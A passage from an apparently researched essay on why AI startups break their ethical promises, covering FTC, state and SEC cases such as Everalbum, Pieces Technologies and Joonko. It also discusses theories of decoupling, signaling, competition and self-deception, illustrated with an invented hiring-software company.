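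It does draw attention to promises whose meaning changes after a company makes them. Suppose Sorrel's founders wrote "We delete applications after 30 days" while running their own model. If they then switched to the supplier that keeps text for 60 days, the promise would be false a month later, although nobody at Sorrel had changed their mind about privacy.

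## Startups whose claims were tested by regulators and courts, 2021 to 2026

A startup that breaks a promise to delete data may be breaking the law, even if no law required it to delete the data. In 2021, Everalbum, a photo-storage startup in San Francisco, settled a case about such a promise. Since then, American authorities have challenged a healthcare company over its advertised error rate and charged several founders with lying to investors. The official records name the companies and quote their claims, which researchers who promise founders anonymity cannot do.

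### How the law treats a voluntary promise

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. No general American law requires a startup to publish ethical principles, but a promise it makes can be deceptive if its conduct contradicts it. The FTC asks whether the statement would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the customer's choice. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a particular customer relied on the promise.

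States have similar laws. The Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). States therefore don't need new AI laws to act against false claims about AI, as the law firm Manatt points out in *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

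Founders who raise money also face securities law. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against fraud, forbids false statements about important facts in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in a private startup. To prove a violation, the authorities must show that the founder knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. An honest mistake about a model's accuracy can therefore count as deceptive advertising without being securities fraud.

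Both kinds of law are easier to apply to claims about facts than to claims about values. Each statement by Sorrel, an invented company, carried very different risks.

| Statement | Audience | Risk of a deception case |
|---|---|---|
| "Every applicant gets a fair chance" | Visitors to the website | Low, because the phrase is too vague to prove false |
| "Yes, we test for bias", before any test | The retailer | High, because it was untrue and the retailer had asked |
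| "Bias-free ranking" | Investors | High if the founders repeat it after the failed test |
| The rule against releasing software that fails the 80% test | Nobody outside Sorrel | Almost none, because no outsider knew of the rule |

Breaking the internal rule probably did the most harm to applicants, yet no outsider could call it deception. (Rejected applicants might still sue under employment law, which applies whatever a company has promised.)

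The official records also differ in how much they prove. The FTC can issue a complaint with only "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law, and companies usually settle before a court decides whether they broke it. A founder who pleads guilty, by contrast, admits the crime in court.

### Everalbum's photos

Everalbum made Ever, an app that stored people's photos and sorted them into albums. About 12 million people had installed it, according to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc*. Solon and Farivar (2019) report in *Ever, the photo storage app, has a side business* that the app dated from 2013. A $16 million round at the end of 2017 made up more than half of the company's total funding, so it had raised less than $32 million by 2019. That made it an early-stage startup by Winecoff and Watkins's definition, although it was about eight years old when it settled.

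Doug Aley, the chief executive, told Solon and Farivar that the company had turned to facial recognition after its leaders realised that a free photo app with a few paid features "wasn't going to be a venture-scale business". The company raised the $16 million after announcing the change. The app's website kept the slogan "Make memories", while a separate site, Ever AI, offered face recognition to companies, police forces and the military. By May 2019 only private companies had signed up. Most of the seven users Solon and Farivar spoke to had not known the company was training the technology on their photos.

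The FTC's case was about two narrower matters. In February 2017 Everalbum launched a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them, and turned it on for all mobile app users without letting them turn it off. From July 2018, a help page told users that when face recognition was on, they were "letting us know that it's ok" to use data about the faces in their photos. But until April 2019, only users in Texas, Illinois, Washington state and the EU had a choice. About 300,000 users eventually made one, and roughly a quarter of them turned face recognition off.

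The company had also told customers who asked about deleting an account that deactivating it would "permanently delete" their photos. About 36,000 people had deactivated their accounts since January 2017. According to the complaint, Everalbum deleted none of their photos until at least October 2019.

Everalbum had been more careful where the law was stricter. Between 2017 and 2019, it built four sets of training images using faces from users' photos. For the June 2018 set, it left out users who appeared to live in Illinois, Texas, Washington or the EU, which all had biometric data laws. For the August 2019 set, it used only the photos of users who had agreed to face recognition. The company could evidently tell these groups apart, so a lack of technical skill does not explain why most users could not turn face recognition off for more than two years.

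Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete former users' photos, the facial data of users who had not consented, and any models it had developed with users' photos. The law firm Perkins Coie knew of no earlier settlement in which the FTC had required a company to delete its algorithms. The terms the FTC announced did not include a fine, but each later violation of the final order could cost the company up to $43,280. After a public comment period, the commissioners voted 4–0 to finalize the settlement.

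Two years earlier, Aley had told Solon and Farivar that the company's privacy policy was "very clear and well articulated" and that he had never heard a complaint. When they first contacted the company, the policy's only hint of the other business was a line saying that users' files might help "improve and train our products". A week later, the company added a sentence explaining that these products included face recognition for business customers. Aley said other news stories had prompted the change.

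Perkins Coie also notes that neither of the complaint's two counts concerns the use of customers' photos for training. One likely reason is that Everalbum had never promised not to use them. The FTC therefore did not charge the company with deception over the practice that most upset the users in the news report, although the settlement required Everalbum to delete the resulting models.

### Error rates and claims of zero bias

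Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records. It was larger than an early-stage startup. FounderNest's company database entry, *Pieces*, lists a founding date of 2015, 51 to 200 employees, and $86 million in total funding. But of these cases, the company's dispute with Texas comes closest to testing a safety promise made by a young AI company.

Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement the model makes up, such as an allergy the patient doesn't have. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces and said the company had made deceptive claims about the accuracy of its software, which at least four major Texas hospitals were using (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement*). *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (Law360, 2024), written by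 lawyers, calls the settlement the first by a state attorney general to apply a consumer protection act to generative AI.

A rate that low is very hard to prove. The announcement does not give the unit, but suppose it meant one severe error per 100,000 summaries. A company that checks n summaries and finds no severe errors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. It would have to check about 300,000 summaries to support a claim of less than 1 in 100,000, and more if it found a severe error. Checking 300,000 summaries at three minutes each would take a doctor 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work.

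The difference matters to patients because hospitals had used Pieces' software to produce more than 10 million documents by September 2025, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*. That many documents would contain about 100 severe errors at a rate of 1 per 100,000, or about 10,000 at a rate of 1 per 1,000.

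Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024). The company said that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products and dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates. It also pointed out that the industry had no common system for classifying such errors by severity, so it had spent several years developing one. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the advertised rate depended on what the company counted as "severe".

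The settlement did not resolve the disagreement or establish that the rate was false. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. It paid nothing, and the agreement expires after five years. The attorney general's announcement called the claims deceptive in one sentence and the figures only "likely inaccurate" in another, which left unclear how much the investigation had shown.

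IntelliVision's claim of zero gender or racial bias is closer to what founders write on principles pages. But IntelliVision was not a startup when the FTC acted, because Nortek Security & Control had bought it in 2018, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision for False or Misleading Claims*. The FTC also alleged that the company had falsely advertised that its software was trained on millions of faces. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that it had used images of about 100,000 people. The settlement became final in January 2025. There appears to be no public record of a comparable case against an early-stage startup over a fairness claim.

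### Founders who lied to investors

Joonko, founded in 2016, sold software that it said used AI to help employers find job candidates from diverse backgrounds. It raised about $10 million in a Series A round in June 2021 and $17 million in a Series B a year later, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Company Charged With Securities Fraud*).

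In June 2024 prosecutors charged Joonko's founder, Ilit Raz, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC (2024) filed a civil case the same day. According to the SEC's complaint, she told investors that Joonko had more than 100 customers, over $1 million in revenue and more than 100,000 active job candidates, and gave them fake testimonials. According to the indictment, some of the famous companies she named had never been customers.

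When an investor became suspicious in 2023 and asked for bank records, Raz sent a forged statement showing an average balance of more than $5 million. The real balance was millions lower. Five days later she sent purchase orders, many of which were fictitious and had forged signatures. Board members investigated, and she admitted to a board representative that she had lied, according to BCLP's *SEC and DOJ Heighten Focus on AI Washing*. Raz resigned, and Joonko filed for bankruptcy in May 2024.

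The Jerusalem Post's *Joonko CEO pleads guilty to $27 million securities fraud* reported in September 2026 that Joonko's CEO had pleaded guilty to securities fraud. She faced up to 20 years in prison.

The Joonko case is the strongest evidence of deception among these cases, because the founder admitted it. But the crime concerned the company's customers and revenue, so the prosecution did not need to examine whether the software helped candidates from diverse backgrounds or ranked them fairly. The SEC's head of enforcement called the case "an old school fraud using new school buzzwords", although the agency's complaint did quote claims about the technology, including that Joonko's matching was "automated from end to end".

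The Joonko case also extended the SEC's campaign against AI fraud to private companies, according to *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*, by Rhinesmith, Marcus and other lawyers at Orrick.

The case involving Nate, a shopping app, is more directly about AI because it concerns how much of the work the software did. In 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Nate's former chief executive, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors through false statements about the company's AI (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). The same office has charged the founder of AllHere Education, a startup that made AI for schools, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft (*CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*). The charges in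 both announcements are accusations, and the defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.

Other founders and executives have pleaded guilty. One, who ran what he presented as an AI video-analysis startup, was sentenced to two and a half years in prison in April 2025 (Ruscoe, *Purported AI Co. Founder Gets 2½ Years For Fraud*, 2025). The government said he had lied about revenue and the investments he had already secured. The former chief executive of another technology company admitted falsifying its accounts, and prosecutors said he had raised tens of millions of dollars by falsely claiming that its AI was detecting fraud in online advertising (Law360, *CEO's AI Fraud Detection Tool Contract Was Fraud, Feds Say*, 2024).

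Prosecutors have continued to bring such cases in 2026. Walter (2026) reports in *How A Founder's AI Pitch Deck Can Become A Crime Scene* that in April they unsealed a ten-count indictment of the chief executive and finance chief of iLearningEngines, a corporate training company. This indictment is also an accusation, and it provides little evidence about early-stage startups unless iLearningEngines was one.

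The convictions confirm that some AI startup founders lie to raise money, as some founders in other industries do, but the cases are poor evidence about whether founders keep their ethical promises.

### Keeping promises or dropping them

A founder who fears a deception case can either make the product match the promise or promise less. Both reduce the legal risk, but promising less is usually cheaper.

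Everalbum's conduct moved closer to its promises well before its 2021 settlement. It gave all its users a choice about face recognition in the same month that reporters contacted it, and it began deleting former users' photos six months later. The timing doesn't show whether the company was responding to the reporters, to the FTC or to its own concerns.

Pieces seems to have changed too. According to Briefly's *AI in healthcare is entering a new era of accountability*, a summary of a Fast Company article, the Texas investigation forced the company to examine how its models behaved in real hospitals. The summary says Pieces improved its models, documentation and safeguards, and benefited from this when Smarter Technologies bought it in September 2025. The account is flattering and includes no error rates from before or after the investigation, so it's weak evidence that the software became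 safer.

The legal terms often let companies comply by changing their claims instead of their products. According to the FTC, its proposed order barred IntelliVision from misrepresenting how well its software works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The company could comply by testing and fixing the software, or by removing the claim from its advertisements. Pieces had to be accurate about its error rate, but the published terms did not require it to lower that rate. Everalbum's settlement was stricter because it required consent and deletion regardless of what the company claimed in future.

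The law can also discourage founders from publishing specific commitments. If Sorrel's founders had published their 80% rule, they would have risked a deception case by breaking it. Keeping it private avoided almost all of that risk. A lawyer might reasonably advise them to keep "Every applicant gets a fair chance" on the website, which would be hard to prove false, and never mention a number.

No published study appears to show whether startups have reacted this way. Researchers could compare archived copies of startups' websites from before and after the Pieces settlement, but fewer promises would not necessarily be bad. If Sorrel replaced "bias-free ranking" with "we test every release and will send you the results", it would be making a smaller claim and giving customers results they could check. If it wrote "we are committed to fairness" instead, it would be at less risk from regulators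 without becoming easier to hold to account.

Founders can't always stay silent, either. The retailer asked Sorrel directly whether it tested for bias, and refusing to answer might have cost the company a $600,000 contract. Enforcement may therefore make public principles vaguer while private questionnaire answers stay as specific as before, which would leave outsiders with even less to compare with the product.

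### Why the cases can't be counted up

It is tempting to treat a short list of cases as a sign that broken promises are rare, or a growing list as a sign that they are becoming more common. Neither follows. The number of cases depends on three things:

cases = number of startups × share that make false claims × share of those that authorities catch

The number of enforcement cases shows how common false claims are only if we also know what share of the startups making them get caught. Suppose five out of 5,000 AI startups end up in an enforcement case (an invented figure). If the authorities catch every startup that makes a false claim, 0.1% of startups make one. If they catch one in 100, 10% do, and if they catch one in 1,000, all of them do.

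The number of cases can also grow because authorities investigate more. The SEC's decision to pursue private companies could have led to the Joonko case even if founders were lying no more often than before.

A company's chance of getting caught also depends on who investigates it. Joonko's fraud was discovered because an investor asked for bank statements and could demand an explanation. Ever's users learned what the company was doing with their photos because two reporters investigated it. A woman whom Sorrel's software wrongly ranked low would know only that she didn't get an interview. To find out why, she would need the other applicants' scores, which only Sorrel and the retailer have.

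## Why the gap persists

A founder who is unlikely to get caught has little to lose by breaking a promise, but that doesn't explain why someone who meant the promise would break it. Scholars have several explanations, most of them developed for other kinds of organisation. Crilly and colleagues found that multinationals facing identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons, so a single explanation probably won't fit every startup either.

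### Too little money and time

Small teams usually blame a lack of money and time. In an invented example, a startup has $1.5 million in cash, spends $125,000 a month and has no revenue yet. Its runway is:

$1,500,000 ÷ $125,000 = 12 months

If the founders delay their launch by three months to collect better data, they spend $375,000, a quarter of their cash, and have nine months left. In practice they lose more than a quarter of their usable time, because they have to raise money before the cash runs out. If raising a round takes six months, the delay leaves them three months instead of six to launch and win customers who would impress investors. A startup with $6 million and the same spending would have four years of runway, and the delay would use only about 6% of it.

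Founders also find it hard to put the benefits of the delay in a budget. *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues, 2023) divides them into money earned or saved, a better reputation, and skills that may be useful later. In its main example, a company with $100 million in revenue spends $1 million on a system for managing AI risks and so avoids a fine of 6% of revenue the next year. After a 10% discount for the wait, avoiding the fine is worth $5.4 million. This assumes that the company would certainly have been fined. If the chance of a fine was one in ten, the company would have spent $1 million to save an average of $540,000.

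The calculation looks worse for a startup. If Sorrel's only revenue were the retailer's $600,000 a year, a 6% fine would be $36,000, while the eight-week repair would have cost about $330,000. A founder may reasonably reject an argument that a large company's finance department would accept.

If money is the main cause of the gap, startups should do more ethical work when they have more cash and less need to raise it. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) offers some support for this, based on interviews with 16 people at 13 companies. One participant, from a hiring company with 10 to 100 employees, said startups have more room for their principles when they aren't trying to raise money. That participant and another at a small healthcare company had used outside grants to pay for longer fairness projects. Others said this work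 expanded in good times and stalled in a downturn. But only four of the 16 worked at companies with 100 employees or fewer.

A lack of money doesn't explain all the evidence. Even the two listed companies in Hopkins and Booth's study had no effective fairness test. A lack of money also explains missing tests much better than it explains false claims. Sorrel's founders couldn't easily afford the repair, but leaving "bias-free" out of their first pitch would have cost them nothing.

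### Principles as ceremony

Decoupling offers a reason for making the claim at all. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations often adopt departments, job titles and procedures because society expects them, whether or not they improve the work. Looking proper helps organisations win support and survive. For example, a university that hires a Nobel Prize winner gains prestige and perhaps grants, even though it gets less teaching for its money.

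Ceremonial rules can interfere with the work because general rules often fit particular jobs badly, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. Managers therefore keep the formal structure, let staff work as they see fit, and avoid measuring results. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates. Outsiders such as accreditors and boards go along with this by accepting credentials at face value, partly because an inspection would suggest that they didn't trust people to do their jobs.

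On this account, the gap should be widest where results are hardest to judge. That fits Hopkins and Booth's finding that teams had accuracy figures ready for investors but no effective way to evaluate fairness. It also fits the retailer, which never asked to see Sorrel's bias test.

The theory fits an eight-person company less well in other respects. Meyer and Rowan describe managers who don't look closely at what their staff do, but Sorrel's founders read the test results themselves. The idea that principles are purely ceremonial also can't explain why roughly half of the surveyed startups with principles reported giving something up for them.

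Meyer and Rowan call the confidence that ceremony produces "in no way fraudulent", because people who publicly commit themselves to a structure often work hard to make it succeed. A startup's principles page could have this effect if an engineer quoted it to the founders before a launch.

A company can also do exactly what its policy requires and achieve very little. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, studied this in a random sample of 200 non-profits around San Francisco. About half had annual budgets below $200,000, though they were not startups. Ninety-three had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some never really put the plan into practice, because they lacked the will or the ability. Others made planning a routine, though it had little connection to their main goals.

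*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* argues that such routines have become the more common and more important problem, as outsiders demand more evidence that organisations follow their policies. It predicts that the routines will make organisations more complicated, keep them constantly reforming and divert resources from their main goals.

Sorrel could run into this problem while obeying its 80% rule. Suppose the founders lengthen the shortlist until it includes 180 of the 200 men (90%) and 156 of the 200 women (78%). The women's rate is now 87% of the men's, so the software passes. But the retailer has time to interview only the top 40 applicants, 28 men and 12 women. Women's chance of an interview is 6% and men's is 14%, so the women's rate is only 43% of the men's. Lengthening the shortlist has not improved women's chances of an interview, even though the company ran its test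 honestly and kept its rule.

### Cheap and costly signals

Even a founder who does careful work may struggle to prove it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes a similar problem for employers, who can't tell in advance which applicants will be productive. Education can help employers identify them even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as productive people find it easier. In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. An amount of education, y, costs the first group y and the second group y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else, so enough education raises a worker's pay by 1. If employers require a y of 1.5, only the productive workers get the education, because it costs them 0.75 and would cost the others 1.5.

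A principles page doesn't help investors identify committed founders, because publishing one takes almost no effort whether or not the founder is committed. Suppose 30 out of 100 founders are committed to their principles and all 100 publish a page. An investor who picks a founder with a page still has a 30% chance of finding a committed one.

Refusing a contract can be more informative. Suppose a reputation for commitment is worth $200,000 to any founder, perhaps through better terms from investors. A committed founder would also give up as much as $150,000 to avoid work she thinks is wrong, while an uncommitted founder would give up nothing. Refusing is therefore worth $350,000 to the committed founder and $200,000 to the uncommitted one.

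| Profit from the contract | Committed founder | Uncommitted founder | What investors can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Refuses | Refuses | Nothing |
| $300,000 | Refuses | Accepts | Which founder is committed |
| $500,000 | Accepts | Accepts | Nothing |

With these numbers, a refusal shows which founder is committed only if the contract would bring in between $200,000 and $350,000. The uncommitted founder can afford to refuse a smaller contract and appear committed, while even the committed founder would accept a larger one.

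Investors also have to find out about the refusal. If the chance of that is only one in ten, the expected gain in reputation falls from $200,000 to $20,000. Refusing is then worth $170,000 to the committed founder, so she accepts the $300,000 contract. When refusals are likely to stay secret, fewer founders will therefore refuse.

A refusal may also reflect how much cash a startup has rather than what its founder values. Autor, an economist at MIT, writes in lecture notes on Spence's signaling model that a signal can cost more than the information is worth to society. For example, a founder might turn away a harmless customer to look good.

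Impink's finding that costly actions, but not principles, were linked to later funding fits the model. But the model depends on somebody being willing to pay for commitment. One investor in Winecoff and Watkins's study suggested selling users' data, and an investor like that might pay less for a principled company. Some companies also hide work they could advertise. A participant at a social media company told Wang and colleagues that the company was working on responsible AI but was afraid to say so publicly, in case journalists criticised the effort.

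### Competitors who launch first

A founder may want every company to test its software and still not test her own. Suppose two startups sell hiring software to the same employers, whose contracts are worth $600,000 in total. Testing costs each startup $60,000. If both test, or neither does, they split the contracts equally. If only one tests, the other launches sooner and wins $480,000 of the contracts. Both founders sincerely object to selling untested software, and each would pay $100,000 to avoid it.

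The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of the founders, counting her dislike of selling untested software as a $100,000 cost.

| | Her rival tests | Her rival doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| She tests | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| She doesn't test | $380,000 | $200,000 |

The founder is $140,000 better off if she doesn't test, whatever her rival does. Her rival faces the same choice, so neither tests and each ends up with $200,000. Both would prefer a rule that made everyone test, because each would then have $240,000. A founder in this position can sincerely call for regulation while doing less than the regulation would require.

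A voluntary pledge wouldn't change her decision unless breaking it cost her more than $140,000 on average. If regulators enforced a compulsory rule but caught only one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed $1.4 million.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competition has this effect on founders. TUM's *Self-assured entrepreneurs are more likely to act against their own pro-environmental values* describes a study in which about 100 German founders assessed hypothetical business opportunities, some harmful to the environment. Even founders with a strong respect for nature sometimes favoured harmful ones. They were more likely to do so when the business climate was difficult and when they were very confident in their entrepreneurial abilities. But judging a hypothetical opportunity is easier than turning down a real one, and the study was about the environment, not AI.

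Competition can also reward careful companies. The participant from the small hiring company told Wang and colleagues that it would win no customers unless it earned the trust of underserved communities and of small businesses that could not risk using biased software. Another, at a large electronics company, thought competing with richer companies was easier on responsible AI than on generative AI. In the example above, if employers insisted on seeing test results, the startup that tested would win most of the contracts, so both founders would test. Competition therefore explains the gap better where customers can't check the product or don't care.

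Founders who want a common rule would be expected to welcome regulation that binds their competitors. Winecoff and Watkins's interviewees mostly welcomed privacy law, but not the FDA's approval process.

### Promises that nobody has defined

The founders in the examples so far knew what their principles required, but founders often don't. Suppose Sorrel's next customer has 200 male and 200 female applicants, of whom 100 men and 60 women are qualified. The software shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else, so 80 men and 48 women make the shortlist.

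A founder could call this fair, because qualified men and women have the same chance of being shortlisted. But the software shortlists 40% of all men and only 24% of all women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, so the software fails Sorrel's 80% rule. To pass without dropping any men, it would have to shortlist 64 women, four more than are qualified. Sorrel could instead drop 20 qualified men, or the founders could ask how the customer decided who was qualified, since that judgement may be biased. "Every applicant gets a fair chance" doesn't settle which option they should choose.

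A sincere founder may also lack the skills to notice the problem. Two of the three Finnish healthcare teams built on components they didn't fully understand. Good intentions can also do some damage. One participant told Wang and colleagues that interested employees sometimes start measuring fairness on their own, using a definition the company has already rejected. The participant also said companies were competing to look responsible although "no one agrees on what's enough".

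If this is the main cause, founders should keep precise promises more often than vague ones, and training should help. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction on startups. The enforcement cases include clear counterexamples. Everalbum's promise to "permanently delete" was about as precise as a promise can be, and the company broke it.

### Self-deception

People can also lose sight of a moral question that they understand perfectly well. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, argue that self-deception lets people act in their own interest while believing that they have kept to their principles. They call this "ethical fading", because the ethical side of a decision fades from view. They identify four things that make it easier, all of which could have affected Sorrel's founders:

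- **Euphemisms.** The founders might call selling software that failed its test "launching and monitoring".
- **A slippery slope.** After they accept a ratio of 75%, accepting 72% at the next release may feel like a small change.
- **Mistakes about causes.** They might blame the retailer's old applications for the result and forget that they chose to launch.
- **A limited view of oneself.** They know how hard they have worked and how much they care, and they never meet the women whom the software rejects.

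Tenbrunsel's later work, as Notre Dame News describes it, holds that people predict they will behave ethically, fail to do so, and then remember that they did. If founders do the same, researchers who ask them about past decisions may get sincere but wrong answers.

Tenbrunsel and Messick's paper sets out a theory but does not test it on founders. The German experiment comes closer, because its researchers concluded that the founders unconsciously adjusted how they saw the relationship between their values and their actions. In *Personal Motives, Moral Disengagement, and Unethical Decisions by Entrepreneurs*, Baron, Zhao and Miao (2015) studied moral disengagement among founders, a way of thinking that switches off a person's usual moral standards. Founders who were more motivated by money disengaged more, and those who disengaged more had a stronger tendency to make unethical decisions.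 These are correlations, so they don't show that wanting money caused the unethical decisions.

Some founders may never notice a moral issue. Bryant (2009), in *Self-regulation and Moral Awareness among Entrepreneurs*, surveyed and interviewed 30 people who had founded and managed companies. He divided them into two groups, partly by their confidence in their abilities as entrepreneurs. The stronger group was more aware of moral issues and connected them with integrity and trust. The weaker group mostly noticed moral issues that involved failure and loss.

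This seems to conflict with the German experiment, in which the most confident founders were more likely to set their values aside. Both results could be right, because noticing a moral issue is different from acting on it. A confident founder might see the problem but decide the company is too important to stop for it. If so, training founders to recognise ethical issues wouldn't be enough. But 30 interviews and one set of hypothetical choices are too little evidence to settle this, and neither study tested whether founders of AI startups kept their principles.

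### Lies told to look established

Other founders know that what they are saying is false. According to *Ethical Considerations of the Legitimacy Lie* (Rutherford, Buller and Stebbins, 2009), customers and investors hesitate to deal with a new company until somebody important has shown confidence in it, so the founder has to make the company look established before it is. A "legitimacy lie" is an intentional misrepresentation of the facts that helps a startup overcome this hesitation.

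These lies also hurt honest founders, because an investor who can't tell good new companies from bad ones will demand better terms from all of them. Rutherford and colleagues compare the founder's position to a friendly game of poker, in which the other players almost expect a bluff, but they don't accept this as a general excuse. Lying may damage the founder's character and the trust that the company depends on, and people with their own money at stake are poor judges of whether a lie will do more good than harm.

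They generally don't treat an honest mistake as unethical, though they would still blame a founder who was careless with the facts. By that standard, Sorrel's founders were careless when they first wrote "bias-free ranking", because they hadn't tested the software. Telling the retailer "Yes, we test for bias" before they had run any test was a legitimacy lie.

Their article also presents an argument without testing it on founders. The argument fits the entrepreneurs who told Winecoff and Watkins that they used the word "AI" to attract money while disliking it, though using a fashionable label isn't always a lie. It fits Joonko less well. If founders lie mainly to win their first important supporters, they should have less reason to lie afterwards, but Joonko's founder sent an investor a forged bank statement in 2023, after the company had raised its Series A and Series B. One possible reason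 is that founders have to tell more lies to support the early ones.

### Telling the explanations apart

These causes can reinforce one another, so removing only one may change little. A founder with five months of cash has more to lose if a competitor launches first. If customers accept a written assurance without checking it, she has more reason to give a false one. If nobody has defined fairness, she can more easily persuade herself that a bad result doesn't count.

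The distinction still matters, because a remedy for one cause can be useless against another.

| If the main cause is | This would probably help | This might not |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of money and time | Paying for tests and repairs | A longer checklist |
| Ceremony | Outside inspection of results | Requiring another policy |
| Weak signals | Letting outsiders verify tests and refusals | A pledge that anyone can sign |
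| Competition | A rule that binds every competitor | Asking each founder to act alone |
| Vague promises or missing skills | Clear definitions and training | Punishing people for missing an undefined standard |
| Self-deception | Letting someone besides the founders stop a launch | Ethics training alone |
| Legitimacy lies | Checking claims before buying or investing | Written assurances that nobody checks |

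Some remedies could do harm. *Ethical Fading*, an article from the law firm Cooley, quotes an account of an experiment in which people who faced a possible fine for breaking an agreement cheated more than people who faced none. According to that account, the fine turned an ethical decision into a financial one. The participants weren't described as founders, and a large enough fine might still have worked. But a small fine could lead a founder to treat it as a cost of doing business. A strict rule for all companies can also fail if it sets the wrong test, because companies would spend their time passing that test, as Sorrel did with its longer shortlist.

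Asking founders why they broke a promise won't identify the cause. In Butcher's *Why Do Good Entrepreneurs Do Bad Things*, the management scholar Dean Shepherd describes founders who do harm and keep a good opinion of themselves by saying they had no choice. A founder who really had no money would give the same answer, so a researcher would have to check the company's accounts to tell them apart.

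An experiment would be better. Researchers could recruit 400 startups that sell hiring software, ask each founder whether they would fix a product that failed a bias test, and then randomly divide the startups into four groups of 100. The results below are invented.

| What the startup receives | Startups that run a bias test |
|---|---|
| A reminder to test | 10 |
| Training in how to test | 15 |
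| A free test with private results | 60 |
| A free test with results sent to customers | 20 |

The jump from 10 to 60 would suggest that cost and effort had kept many startups from testing. The drop from 60 to 20 would suggest that many founders would test only if outsiders couldn't see the results, which ceremony and legitimacy lies would explain better than a lack of money. Training would seem to make little difference.

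To learn more, the researchers could offer to pay for repairs at a randomly chosen half of the startups that failed the private test. Suppose 30 failed. If 12 of the 15 funded startups made the repairs, compared with three of the 15 unfunded ones, money would clearly matter. If nearly all 30 founders had predicted that they would make repairs, the 12 unfunded founders who didn't may have deceived themselves or underestimated the cost. Any founder who saw the failed test and kept advertising "bias-free" software could no longer claim ignorance.

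Researchers could examine the role of competition by giving free tests to every startup in some markets and to only one startup in others. If founders were more likely to delay launches to fix problems when their rivals were also testing, that would support the idea that they were waiting for a common rule. No one appears to have published a study like this on AI startups.
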